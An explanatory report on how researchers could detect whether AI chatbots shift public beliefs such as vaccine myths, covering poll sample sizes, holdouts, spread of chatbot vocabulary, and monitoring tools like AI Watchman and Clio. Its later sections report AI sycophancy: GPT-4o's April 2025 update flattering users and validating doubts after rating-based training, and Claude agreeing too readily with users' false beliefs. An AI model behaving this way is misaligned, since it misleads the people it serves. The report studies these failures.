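If a fifth of adults use AI weekly and that use caused the entire 15-point gap, it would raise national belief in the myth by 0.20 × 15, or 3 percentage points. Sampling error alone gives the gap a margin of about 7 points either way, so this maximum could be between 1.5 and 4.5 points. Including occasional users doubles the maximum to 6 points, because belief is 26% among all adults and 20% among people who never use AI for health.

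A rise of three percentage points in the share of people who doubt the vaccine would matter where coverage is near the herd immunity threshold. If a quarter of the new doubters refused the vaccine for their children, coverage would eventually fall by about 0.75 points.

The ceiling is rough because the true effect could be larger. If AI users would otherwise have believed the myth less than non-users, chatbots must have raised belief among users by more than the gap between the two groups. The calculation also assumes that chatbots don't affect people who don't use them.

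The trend in national belief is another check on whether the gaps are causal, but it is too imprecise to be decisive. If the gaps were entirely causal, the growth in AI use since June 2024 should have added about 2 points to national belief in the myth. Belief rose by 2 points between June 2023 and May 2026, but the margin of error on that rise is about 4 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 2 to a rise of 6. KFF reasonably describes it as no notable change.

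### How many people a poll has to ask

To compare two separate samples, such as two waves of a poll or two arms of a trial, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where p is the share who hold the belief and d is the change to be detected. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the poll an 80% chance of finding the change if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. With p at 25% and d at 1 percentage point, n is about 29,400. Halving the change to be detected quadruples the number of people.

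That formula assumes simple random sampling, in which everyone has the same chance of selection. KFF deliberately sampled some groups more heavily and then weighted the answers to match the population, which makes the results less precise. Its margin of error is 3 points, whereas a simple random sample of 2,480 people would have a margin of 2 points. KFF therefore needs about 2.3 times as many people as a simple random sample would for the same precision. The multiplier is approximate because KFF rounds its margin.

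| Change to be detected | People per wave, simple random sampling | People per wave, with KFF's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,200 | 2,700 |
| 3 points | 3,300 | 7,500 |
| 2 points | 7,400 | 17,000 |
| 1 point | 29,400 | 68,000 |
| 0.5 points | 118,000 | 271,000 |

Two simple random samples of 2,480 people could reliably detect a change of 3.4 percentage points, but with KFF's actual precision, the change would have to be about 5 points. The national effect of AI could be at the 3-point ceiling, and two waves of this poll would usually miss it.

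Parents matter most for vaccination, but the poll included only 682 parents of children under 18, 36% of whom leaned towards the myth. Even with simple random sampling, belief among parents would have to change by about 7 points between two waves of this size for the poll to detect it reliably. Parents who had skipped or delayed a childhood vaccine were more likely to lean towards the myth than other parents (57% versus 30%), so a change in this group would be worth catching early.

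### Asking the same people again

A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can detect smaller changes than separate samples of the same size. Most people give similar answers each time, so the lasting differences between them cancel out. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.8, detecting a 1-point change takes about 5,900 people (29,400 × (1 − 0.8)) instead of two separate samples of 29,400. Researchers can raise the correlation by averaging several questions on the same belief, as Velez and colleagues did with three questions on basic income.

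The difficulty is keeping people in the panel. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) describes an American panel that started with 1,999 people in September 2026. Of these, 70% returned in October and 52% in November. At that rate, a panel that needs 5,900 people in its third wave has to recruit about 11,400. Standing panels are already recruited and lose fewer people. West Health used Gallup's for a study of 5,660 adults in late 2025 that included questions about AI and health.

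A panel can also show whether doubt or chatbot use came first. If new users already leaned towards the myth a year before they started, chatbots did not give them the idea. A panel also separates new users from long-standing ones. This matters because NORC found that AI use for health rose most among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older, so KFF's weekly users in 2026 were partly different people from those in 2024.

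But the order of events doesn't establish the cause. A child's frightening diagnosis may lead a parent to start asking a chatbot about health and to start doubting vaccines in the same month.

The comparison also gets worse as non-users become rarer. The share of adults who never use AI for health fell by about 11 points a year between 2024 and 2026. At that pace, none would be left by early 2030, and the last ones would be unusual people. Non-users also already have some exposure to AI. In KFF's March poll, eight in ten adults came across AI-generated content at least several times a week, and 68% had used a search engine for health information in the past year. Many of those searchers would have seen an AI summary above the results. Comparisons based on social media use have the same problem, because KFF found that even people who never use social media for health advice had recently seen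 health content there.

### Letting chance decide who gets the chatbot

In a randomised holdout, a developer keeps a randomly chosen group of users on an old version while everyone else gets the new one, then surveys both groups. People who already doubt vaccines can't choose their version, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the change. A developer with a billion weekly users could hold back 1% of them and have a comparison group of 10 million people. The hard part would be persuading enough users in both groups to answer questions about vaccines, and making sure that the new version did not affect who answered.

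Withholding AI altogether is much less realistic. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues write in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that an experiment depriving businesses of AI's possible benefits "seems improbable". People denied one chatbot could also use another. A developer could more easily hold back a single change from some users, such as a new way of describing vaccine side effects. That would still work if everybody used chatbots, but it would measure only the difference between the versions. If both versions made parents slightly more doubtful about vaccines, the holdout would not show it.

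Spillover, the influence that passes from users to non-users, causes a different error. Suppose 80% of people use a chatbot and it raises belief in a myth among users by 4 points. Belief also rises among non-users, because they hear the claim from relatives and friends.

| Rise among non-users | Measured difference | True average rise in the population | People needed per group to detect the difference |
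|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4 points | 3.2 points | 1,800 |
| 1 point | 3 points | 3.4 points | 3,300 |
| 2 points | 2 points | 3.6 points | 7,400 |
| 3 points | 1 point | 3.8 points | 29,400 |

The measured difference falls by three quarters while the true effect grows. In the last row, a researcher who treated the 1-point difference as the effect on users, and multiplied it by the 80% who use the chatbot, would estimate a national effect of 0.8 points instead of the true 3.8. Detecting the difference also takes a sample sixteen times as large. The poll is open to the same error, because the 20% among KFF's non-users may already include some influence from chatbots.

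Randomising whole towns would reduce the problem but require far more people, because residents of the same town tend to resemble one another, so each additional person adds less information. With 200 people surveyed per town and a correlation of just 0.01 between neighbours' answers, the sample has to be 1 + 199 × 0.01, or about three, times as large. Detecting a 1-point difference would then take about 440 towns in each arm. People in different towns could also still influence one another when much of the conversation happens online.

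### Facebook's launch, college by college

The best precedent for measuring a technology's effect on a whole community is a study of Facebook, which started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other colleges over the next two and a half years. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this staggered launch to estimate Facebook's effect on students. It combined launch dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey that began before Facebook existed.

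Difference-in-differences compares changes between groups instead of levels. In an invented example, belief in a vaccine myth rises from 24% to 27% in states that have a vaccine chatbot and from 22% to 24% in states still waiting for it. The estimated effect is 3 − 2, or 1 percentage point. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the two groups of states and anything that moves belief everywhere by the same amount.

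Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival at a college worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they equate to a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%. The survey did not record who used Facebook, but about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005, so knowing whether Facebook had reached a college was enough. Comparing whole colleges also captured the effect on students who didn't use the site but lived among people who did. An experiment that paid a few isolated users to quit would miss much of that effect.

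In *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), Dean Eckles argues that the evidence is weaker than it looks. Facebook began with elite universities and seems to have given priority to places where a competitor might appear, rather than choosing colleges at random. Students at the first colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect. The method assumes that, without Facebook, students' mental health would have changed by the same amount at Harvard and at community colleges. The result is also no longer statistically significant if either the first or the last group of colleges is left out. Without the first group, the estimate is 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040.

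Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group may bias the estimate downwards, because those students had used Facebook longest and some were at higher risk. Eckles answered that the students' higher risk made it harder to trust that the groups would have changed in parallel. Eckles's argument is stronger, but the lower estimate is still compatible with the original.

The same problem could produce a false effect for a chatbot. Suppose belief in a myth rises by a tenth everywhere for reasons unrelated to AI, from 30% to 33% in some states and from 20% to 22% in others. If the chatbot launched first in the 30% states, difference-in-differences would show a 1-point effect that the chatbot did not cause. A company could prevent this by launching in the states in random order.

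Facebook's effect was also measurable only while some colleges were still waiting for access. Once they all had it, no unexposed group remained for measuring the effect of longer use, and Braghieri and colleagues could follow at most two and a half years of exposure. Their study appeared sixteen years after Facebook opened to the general public. It was possible because the health survey had a baseline and an internet archive had saved copies of Facebook's front page, which they used to reconstruct most of the dates it launched at colleges.

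OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the general public from the start, so there was no staggered rollout like Facebook's to study for chatbots as a whole. But several companies have announced chatbots specifically for health, and if they launched them region by region and published the dates, researchers could start surveying people before each launch. Spillover would be harder to contain than it was at Facebook's colleges, where students could at first connect only with others at the same college.

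### Bans, outages and updates

Sometimes a government or a technical fault cuts off a whole country's access to a chatbot. Italy's regulator had ChatGPT blocked over privacy concerns from 31 March to 28 April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days of the block and then recovered.

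Losing access to a chatbot immediately affects work that relies on it, but a belief it encouraged can persist. At the slower rate of fading in the persuasion trials, 82% of an effect remains after a month. If monthly conversations had raised belief among users by 2.8 points, a four-week ban would lower it by only about half a point. Detecting that drop would take 118,000 people in each wave, even if all of them were users, and the drop from an outage of a few hours would be too small to detect in practice.

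Vaccination dates are better than opinion polls for measuring the effects of a short chatbot ban. About 300,000 American children reach the age for a first MMR dose each month. If a chatbot's discouraging answers had been causing parents to miss appointments, a one-month ban should raise on-time vaccination for that month's children, and the rate should then fall back. With that many children, chance would hide only changes smaller than about 0.2 percentage points, but holidays, clinic closures and vaccine news could easily cause a change that size. A comparison with a similar country without a ban would help. A ban is more informative when chatbot use is widespread, because more people lose access, but they also have more rival chatbots to switch to.

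Model updates happen far more often than bans, and researchers can study them without a group of non-users by comparing beliefs just before and just after an update, as Qiu and colleagues did with the variety of ideas in people's messages. But a new version reaches everyone at about the same time as the week's news, which makes their effects hard to separate, and spillover spreads the update's effect over the following months. A monthly poll of 2,500 people would need about a year on each side of an update to detect a 1-point change, and several more updates would have come out by then. A developer could avoid most of these problems by releasing the update to randomly chosen users first, which would turn it into a holdout.

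### Comparing one chatbot with another

When nearly everyone uses a chatbot, researchers can still compare users of different chatbots. KFF's poll doesn't allow this comparison because its question named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together as examples. KFF could easily add a question about which chatbot people use, but the groups would be small. If about 500 weekly users were divided equally among three providers, the poll could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more between any two.

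People also choose their chatbot, and the choice may reflect their politics, their job or how much they distrust large companies. It would be better to compare people who didn't choose, such as employees whose company switched providers and employees of similar companies that didn't. These employees may still use a different chatbot at home, and they may tell users of other chatbots what they read. Both would make the providers look more alike than they are.

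A slant that all chatbots shared would be the hardest to find. If every model made vaccines sound slightly riskier than they are, and nearly everyone used one, national belief could shift without any difference showing up between users, regions or providers. Polls might detect the change, but researchers would have no unaffected group for comparison. They would need evidence they could trace to AI, such as the words that chatbots overuse or records of the answers people received.

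## Words spread by chatbots: a population change that was detected and traced

Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous" far more often than people did. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, these words became more common in scientific papers and then in unscripted speech. One person saying "delve" doesn't show that a chatbot influenced them, but the increase was easy to measure across millions of documents. The words that became more common were ones ChatGPT used unusually often, which suggested that chatbots were the source.

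### Counting surplus words

To estimate how many people COVID-19 had killed, researchers compared total deaths with the number that earlier years would have led them to expect. They did not need to know why each person had died. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to words. They used 15.1 million English abstracts (the summaries at the top of research papers) from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it, and projected the share for 2024:

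expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (rise from 2021 to 2022).

The projection leaves out 2023 because chatbots might already have affected that year's abstracts. If a word became rarer between 2021 and 2022, the projection keeps it at its 2022 level, which keeps the estimated surplus low. For example, if a word appeared in 20% of abstracts in 2021 and 21% in 2022, the projection for 2024 would be 23%. If the true figure were 28%, the surplus would be 5 percentage points.

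The share of PubMed abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so this amounts to about 78,000 extra abstracts with the word. If chatbots account for the increase, they helped with at least 5.2% of abstracts. "Delves" was still much rarer than "potential", but it was 28 times as common as expected.

One abstract can contain several of these words, so adding their surpluses together would count some abstracts more than once. Kobak and colleagues instead counted abstracts with at least one word from a group. The surplus was 13.6 percentage points for a group of 291 rare words and 13.4 for a separate group of ten common words. The researchers concluded that chatbots had helped with at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024.

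The kinds of words that became more common make explanations other than chatbots unlikely. In 2021 the method flagged 190 words, nearly all about the subject of the research, such as "respiratory". In 2024 it flagged 454, nearly all style words, such as "underscores". A new disease changes what scientists write about, but it gives researchers in unrelated fields no reason to change their style.

The true share of AI-assisted papers is much higher than 13.5%, because a chatbot can edit an abstract without adding any of these words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, allow for this. Let h be the share of human-written abstracts that contain a word, a the share of AI-assisted ones that do, and β the share of all abstracts that are AI-assisted. The share observed is then

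q = (1 − β)h + βa, so β = (q − h) / (a − h).

Nobody knows a, but it can't exceed 1, so β is at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%, so β was at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. With large groups of words and the full text of papers, the estimate for that month is 89%.

That figure depends on a projection from 2018–2022, which becomes less reliable every year. The method also cannot distinguish a scientist who pasted in a chatbot's sentence from one who has started to write like a chatbot unaided. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the effect of unaided imitation to be much smaller.

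### From writing to speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence of influence on people, because a speaker in conversation has to come up with the word. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 English podcast episodes (737,083 hours) in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), a study they have since extended to April 2026. They kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking, and trained a program to screen out scripted ones.

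For each word, the researchers built a comparison series, called a synthetic control, from a weighted average of other words whose use had followed almost the same path in the six years before ChatGPT's release. They chose these from words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and excluded words with similar meanings, since someone who starts saying "delve" may say "explore" less. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the word and its synthetic control after the release.

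The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below the comparison series.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sports | −7% | not given |
| Sample across all subjects | +9% | −35% |

The 95% interval for science and technology runs from 22% to 63%. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the calculation for 100 words that ChatGPT should not have affected, none departed from its comparison series as sharply as "delve". They also tried 28 false release dates before the real one and found no acceleration in the use of words that ChatGPT favours. Stronger evidence is that the words ChatGPT favoured most tended to rise most. Of the 36 words in the top 1%, 28 became more common. Coincidence could explain one word's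 rise, but is much less likely to explain so many on a list based on ChatGPT's word use.

An experiment with 496 people showed how this could happen. They played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The experiment doesn't show whether the habit lasts longer than a few minutes.

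Scripts written with AI can look like a change in how people speak. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found chatbot-style words in about 1,000 machine-learning conference talks, but speakers often prepare such talks in writing. The problem is more obvious in parliaments. TechRound reports a large increase since 2022 in British MPs' use of words such as "streamline", and Gizmodo describes suspicion over "I rise to speak", an American phrase. Neither proves that a chatbot wrote a given speech, but Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports AI-assisted text in almost a tenth of some 3,000 Swedish motions, none of which disclosed it.

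Some scripted speech probably remains in the podcasts too, since the screening program was about 90% accurate. If a tenth of the remaining episodes were scripted, "delve" would have to become 5.4 times as common in those episodes to produce the whole 44% rise (0.9 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 1.44). That is plausible, since "delves" became 28 times as common as expected in abstracts. Scripts could explain a good part of the rise, although the experiment makes some real influence on speakers likely.

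### Replications and failures

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22.1 million words of conversational podcasts from before and after 2022. Use of words that chatbots favour rose by about 23% overall, while use of their synonyms rose by about 3%, which could be chance. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, close to the result of Yakura and colleagues. But at the rates reported, the word occurred only about 30 times before and 50 times after, too few for the increase to be statistically significant.

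Other results fit the chatbot explanation less well. "Realm" and "crucial", two supposed chatbot words, became significantly rarer. "Align" became more common, possibly because the speakers were discussing how to align AI with human values. Many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open. A word can also spread in print without spreading in speech. "Underscore" was the strongest marker in biomedical papers, according to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), but it declined in the podcasts Yakura and colleagues studied.

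The pattern extends beyond English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a GPT model finish half-sentences from news articles and compared its endings with the journalists' to find the words it overused. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, the 20 most overused words in each language became 15.1% more common in the news on average, while comparison words became 4.5% rarer. But in eight languages, the overused words became less common.

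Word use can change without a change in ideas. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified 796 words that surged after 2022 in a set of 2.5 million scientific papers, but the papers' topics and structure mostly continued earlier trends. The range of topics in health and life sciences seemed to narrow faster after 2022, but most of that narrowing disappeared when the researchers removed standard passages, such as those on licensing and authors' roles, which more journals had begun to include.

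*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI-text detector classified about 35% of new websites in mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. In months with more AI text, websites were more alike in meaning and more positive in tone, but accuracy and variety of style did not fall significantly. These comparisons are weak evidence of AI's effect because the AI share grew over the period and would correlate with anything else that grew. They also describe only what is online, not what readers came to believe.

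### Why beliefs are harder to trace than words

Researchers could trace the spread of these words to ChatGPT because it had a known release date, they had a dense record of word use from before the release, the words were distinctive, and they could compare them with other words that should not have changed. Beliefs about vaccines meet these conditions less well.

ChatGPT's release date is less useful for tracing changes in beliefs than changes in vocabulary. Little else happened in late 2022 that would make people say "meticulous" more often, but outbreaks, politicians and news stories all affect what people think of vaccines. Parents also started asking chatbots about health at different times, so any effect on their beliefs would be spread over years.

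There is much less data on beliefs than on words. With a million abstracts a year, a change of 0.2 percentage points in the use of a common word is detectable, while two waves of KFF's poll can reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more. The earliest KFF figure given above for the autism myth is from June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release. Simulations can't replace the missing data. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, ran 50,000 group discussions to study AI's effect on opinion, but language models played all the people.

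Comparison beliefs are easier to find if researchers look beyond vaccines. They could record chatbots' answers on several hundred unrelated statements, then test whether public opinion moved most where it had differed most from those answers. This would parallel the finding that the words ChatGPT favours rose most in use. A politician might explain a rise in one myth, but probably not a pattern across hundreds of statements. The test could still mislead if public opinion was already moving toward the chatbots' answers for other reasons.

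Distinctiveness is the hardest condition to meet. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold. But a parent who fears that the MMR vaccine causes autism could have got the idea from a chatbot, a friend or a broadcast, and nothing in the fear itself would reveal which.

### Could an argument serve as a marker?

Parents' reasons for a doubt might reveal more about its source than the doubt itself. Suppose that 2% of doubtful parents got their doubt from a chatbot, and that a fifth of that 2% repeat an unusual argument that only 1% of other doubters use. About 1.4% of all doubtful parents (0.4% + 0.98%) would then use the argument, and 29% of those would have got their doubt from a chatbot. That share is too low to identify the source of any one parent's doubt, but the excess method only requires detecting the surplus of 0.4 points.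 Detecting it reliably would take about 13,000 doubtful parents in each wave of a survey.

A better marker would be a claim that comes only from a chatbot. Chatbots sometimes invent references, and a parent who cites a nonexistent study must have got it, directly or through other people, from whoever or whatever made it up. Such errors are probably too rare and varied to use for measuring a population's beliefs, but they could show how far a chatbot's answers spread.

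Developers could also create markers on purpose, as the experiment with "mug" and "cup" did. A chatbot might explain vaccine safety with one of two equally accurate comparisons, chosen at random for each user who had agreed to take part. Researchers would later ask parents to explain vaccine safety in their own words. If non-users repeated one of the comparisons, that would help measure spillover, which ordinary trials miss. The method has a serious weakness, though, because people often remember the point of an explanation but forget its wording, and they can repeat a comparison without having changed their minds.

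### How quickly markers fade

"Delve" worked as a marker for less than two years. Its surplus in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and later turned negative. Geng and Trotta (2025) report in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" and "intricate" started to decline in abstracts of scientific preprints in April 2024, soon after researchers had publicly named them as chatbot words. They think writers were avoiding the words, because OpenAI didn't release its next main model, GPT-4o, until May. "Significant", which had attracted less attention, kept rising.

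The models' word choices also changed. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-4o still raised the odds of "delve" about 40-fold, but GPT-5 used the word less than human authors did. *Beyond Via* (2026) notes that different models also prefer different words. A word list based on ChatGPT may therefore miss the influence of other models.

Researchers would therefore need to update their markers with each major model and keep the list private until they had finished surveying. They also can't wait for the harm to appear. If a chatbot's answer led parents to skip the vaccine for their one-year-old in 2023, school records will show the missing dose when the child starts kindergarten around 2027. By then, the model may be gone and the parents may not remember what it said.

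## Recording what chatbots say: AI Watchman and developers' logs

To link a change in belief to a chatbot, researchers need to know what the chatbot was telling people when the change began. They usually can't find this out afterwards, and *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) explains why.

Chatbot answers vary at random, and developers adjust their models and hidden instructions, sometimes without announcing it. Many answers disappear when the user closes the page, including Google's AI summaries and ChatGPT's answers to people who have not logged in. The same model can also behave differently in different products because companies add filters that block or alter some questions. Since 2024, several chatbots have gained a memory of earlier conversations, so two people who type the same question may get different answers.

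A saved copy of the old model would therefore not be enough to reproduce what a parent read in 2024. Researchers would also need that day's instructions and filters, any web pages the chatbot retrieved, and whatever information it had stored about the parent. Metaxa and Engler conclude that someone has to ask chatbots the same questions regularly and save the answers, before anyone knows which ones will matter.

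### Asking the same questions on a schedule

Metaxa helped build a system of this kind, AI Watchman, which tracks what models refuse to write. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe collecting 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, most of them from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, plus 20 that Chinese websites often censor. The system sends each model the words "repeat after me" and the text of a page, then records whether the model refuses. The text never changes, so a change in refusals has to come from the model or from chance.

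In the 2025 paper, the models were queried every two weeks because one round took about ten days, though Metaxa and Engler describe the queries as weekly. Only OpenAI's separate moderation filter was checked weekly.

| System | Refused, all topics | Refused, topics sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
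| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

AI Watchman also detected two sudden changes that OpenAI had not announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% within two weeks. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, as Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion pills. Metaxa and Engler report that the abortion figure returned to normal a week later.

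These percentages come from very few pages. The rise on abortion came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". To see how much could be due to chance, Dai and colleagues sent some pages another 100 times each to GPT-4.1, whose abortion refusals had also jumped. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. But it refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. A page with a 75% chance of refusal would give different results in two successive rounds 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time, even if the model had not changed.

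Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased, but they can only speculate about why. Metaxa and Engler likewise write that such data "cannot prove a definitive causal link" to a company's decisions.

Repeating every query would separate real changes from chance, but it would be expensive. Dai and colleagues estimate that running the system weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in fees to OpenAI and DeepSeek, and that repeats could easily multiply this by a hundred. That would be over a million dollars a year to monitor two companies' models in two languages. A monitor that covered only vaccines could repeat each query many more times for the same money.

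A vaccine monitor would not learn much from counting refusals, though, because a parent who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. Models are also moving from open refusals to summaries and partial answers, which AI Watchman does not count. For example, when DeepSeek was asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it instead produced text calling the island an "inalienable part of China". For vaccines, saving whole answers and scoring how harmful they make the vaccine sound, as in the Facebook research, would work better.

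Such a monitor could detect small changes. By the formula used earlier for polls, reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of one-sided answers takes about 3,800 answers before the change and 3,800 after it. A program can collect that many in a day, while surveying that many parents takes weeks and costs far more. The monitor would still have to imitate different kinds of user, because an account with no history may get answers that no long-standing user sees.

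### A single check of vaccine answers

In October 2026 a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania informally tested ChatGPT's answers about the measles vaccine. Pennsylvania had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases that year, the most of any state. The centre's questions included whether to vaccinate a child, whether the vaccine causes autism and whether healthy food protects against measles (Ross, 2026, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*).

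The answers were generally sound. ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination, gave the right ages for both doses, and wrote that the best evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism. When the testers then asked what to tell a doctor to support their decision not to vaccinate, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help write questions about their concerns. It found a local practice that accepts unvaccinated children, but noted that accepting them was different from being willing to sign an exemption.

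This is useful evidence against the idea that ChatGPT routinely repeats the autism myth, at least in October 2026. It can't show what ChatGPT was writing in May, when KFF found more belief in the myth among frequent users, or what it writes to a parent after months of anxious conversations. The eight questions the centre listed could also miss a fairly common fault. If one answer in ten were misleading, eight answers would all be fine 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To be reasonably confident that fewer than one in a hundred is misleading, a tester needs about 300 good answers in a row.

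### Counting conversations without reading them

Test questions don't show what parents actually ask, or how often. Developers' logs do, and Anthropic's tool Clio lets the company look for patterns in them without its staff reading the conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. A language model summarises what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out names and other personal details.
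2. A program groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model describes each cluster.
3. The program drops clusters with few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another model rates each description from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

An analyst might then see that 4,000 conversations in a week were about delaying the MMR vaccine, without seeing any of them.

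Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio on 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which they divide into three categories:

- **Reality distortion**, where the conversation could give the user false beliefs.
- **Value judgment distortion**, where the user leaves moral judgements to the AI.
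- **Action distortion**, where the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases of any category, the rate was about 5% in conversations about health and wellness, compared with under 1% for software development. In 0.048% of all conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. The usual mechanism was Claude agreeing too readily with something the user already suspected, rather than inventing a fact. A chatbot might strengthen a parent's doubts about a vaccine in the same way.

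Rates this low are sensitive to classification errors. Another Claude model rated the conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. By that standard, a "moderate" from one and a "severe" from the other count as agreement. If the model wrongly rated even one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up 0.05 percentage points of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the figures as precise. They also looked at each conversation on its own, so they usually couldn't tell what the user did next. Users of other chatbots may have different experiences.

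The larger problem is that the scale can miss answers that shift beliefs slowly. An accurate answer that dwells on rare vaccine side effects would probably score "none" or "mild", even though many such answers could add up, as the unflagged Facebook links seem to have done. The limit is in the scale rather than in Clio, since a developer could add another scale for one-sided vaccine answers and count those too. That count would supply the exposure figure for an estimate that multiplies exposure by effect.

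### Even the developer had no continuous record

To see whether these patterns had changed, Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They used these because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The share of these interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025.

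The rise is hard to interpret. A shift towards the riskiest subjects can't explain all of it, because it also occurred within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models, but a new model alone should have caused a jump, and the increase took months. Another possible cause is a change in who leaves ratings. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the total falls to 800 and the disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.25%, even though there are still only 50 disempowering conversations.

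Anthropic could have avoided this difficulty by counting each type of conversation every week and keeping the counts after deleting the text. For vaccination, it would have to keep the counts for at least five years, since school records may not show a missed dose until then.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. A developer that trains a model on such ratings can therefore encourage the behaviour it wants to avoid.

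Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

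The update did well in the automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched early use and user feedback over the next two days. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

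A slower drift could easily have escaped notice. People could compare the sycophantic version with the markedly different one they had used a few days earlier. GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in under a year, so it could also have changed gradually. Suppose a developer holds back any update that makes the chatbot endorse users' false claims at least 3 percentage points more often than the previous version did. Five updates that each add 2 points would all pass, and the total rise would be 10 points. If the developer also compared each update with the original version, the second would fail because the total rise would have reached 4 points.

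User feedback is more likely to catch some kinds of influence than others. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people noticed bias in a chatbot that quietly argued against their views. The ratings of Claude and GPT-4o suggest that people are less likely to object to a chatbot that agrees with them. Complaints may therefore give some warning if a chatbot discourages parents who trust a vaccine from using it, but little if it deepens the doubts of parents who are already worried.

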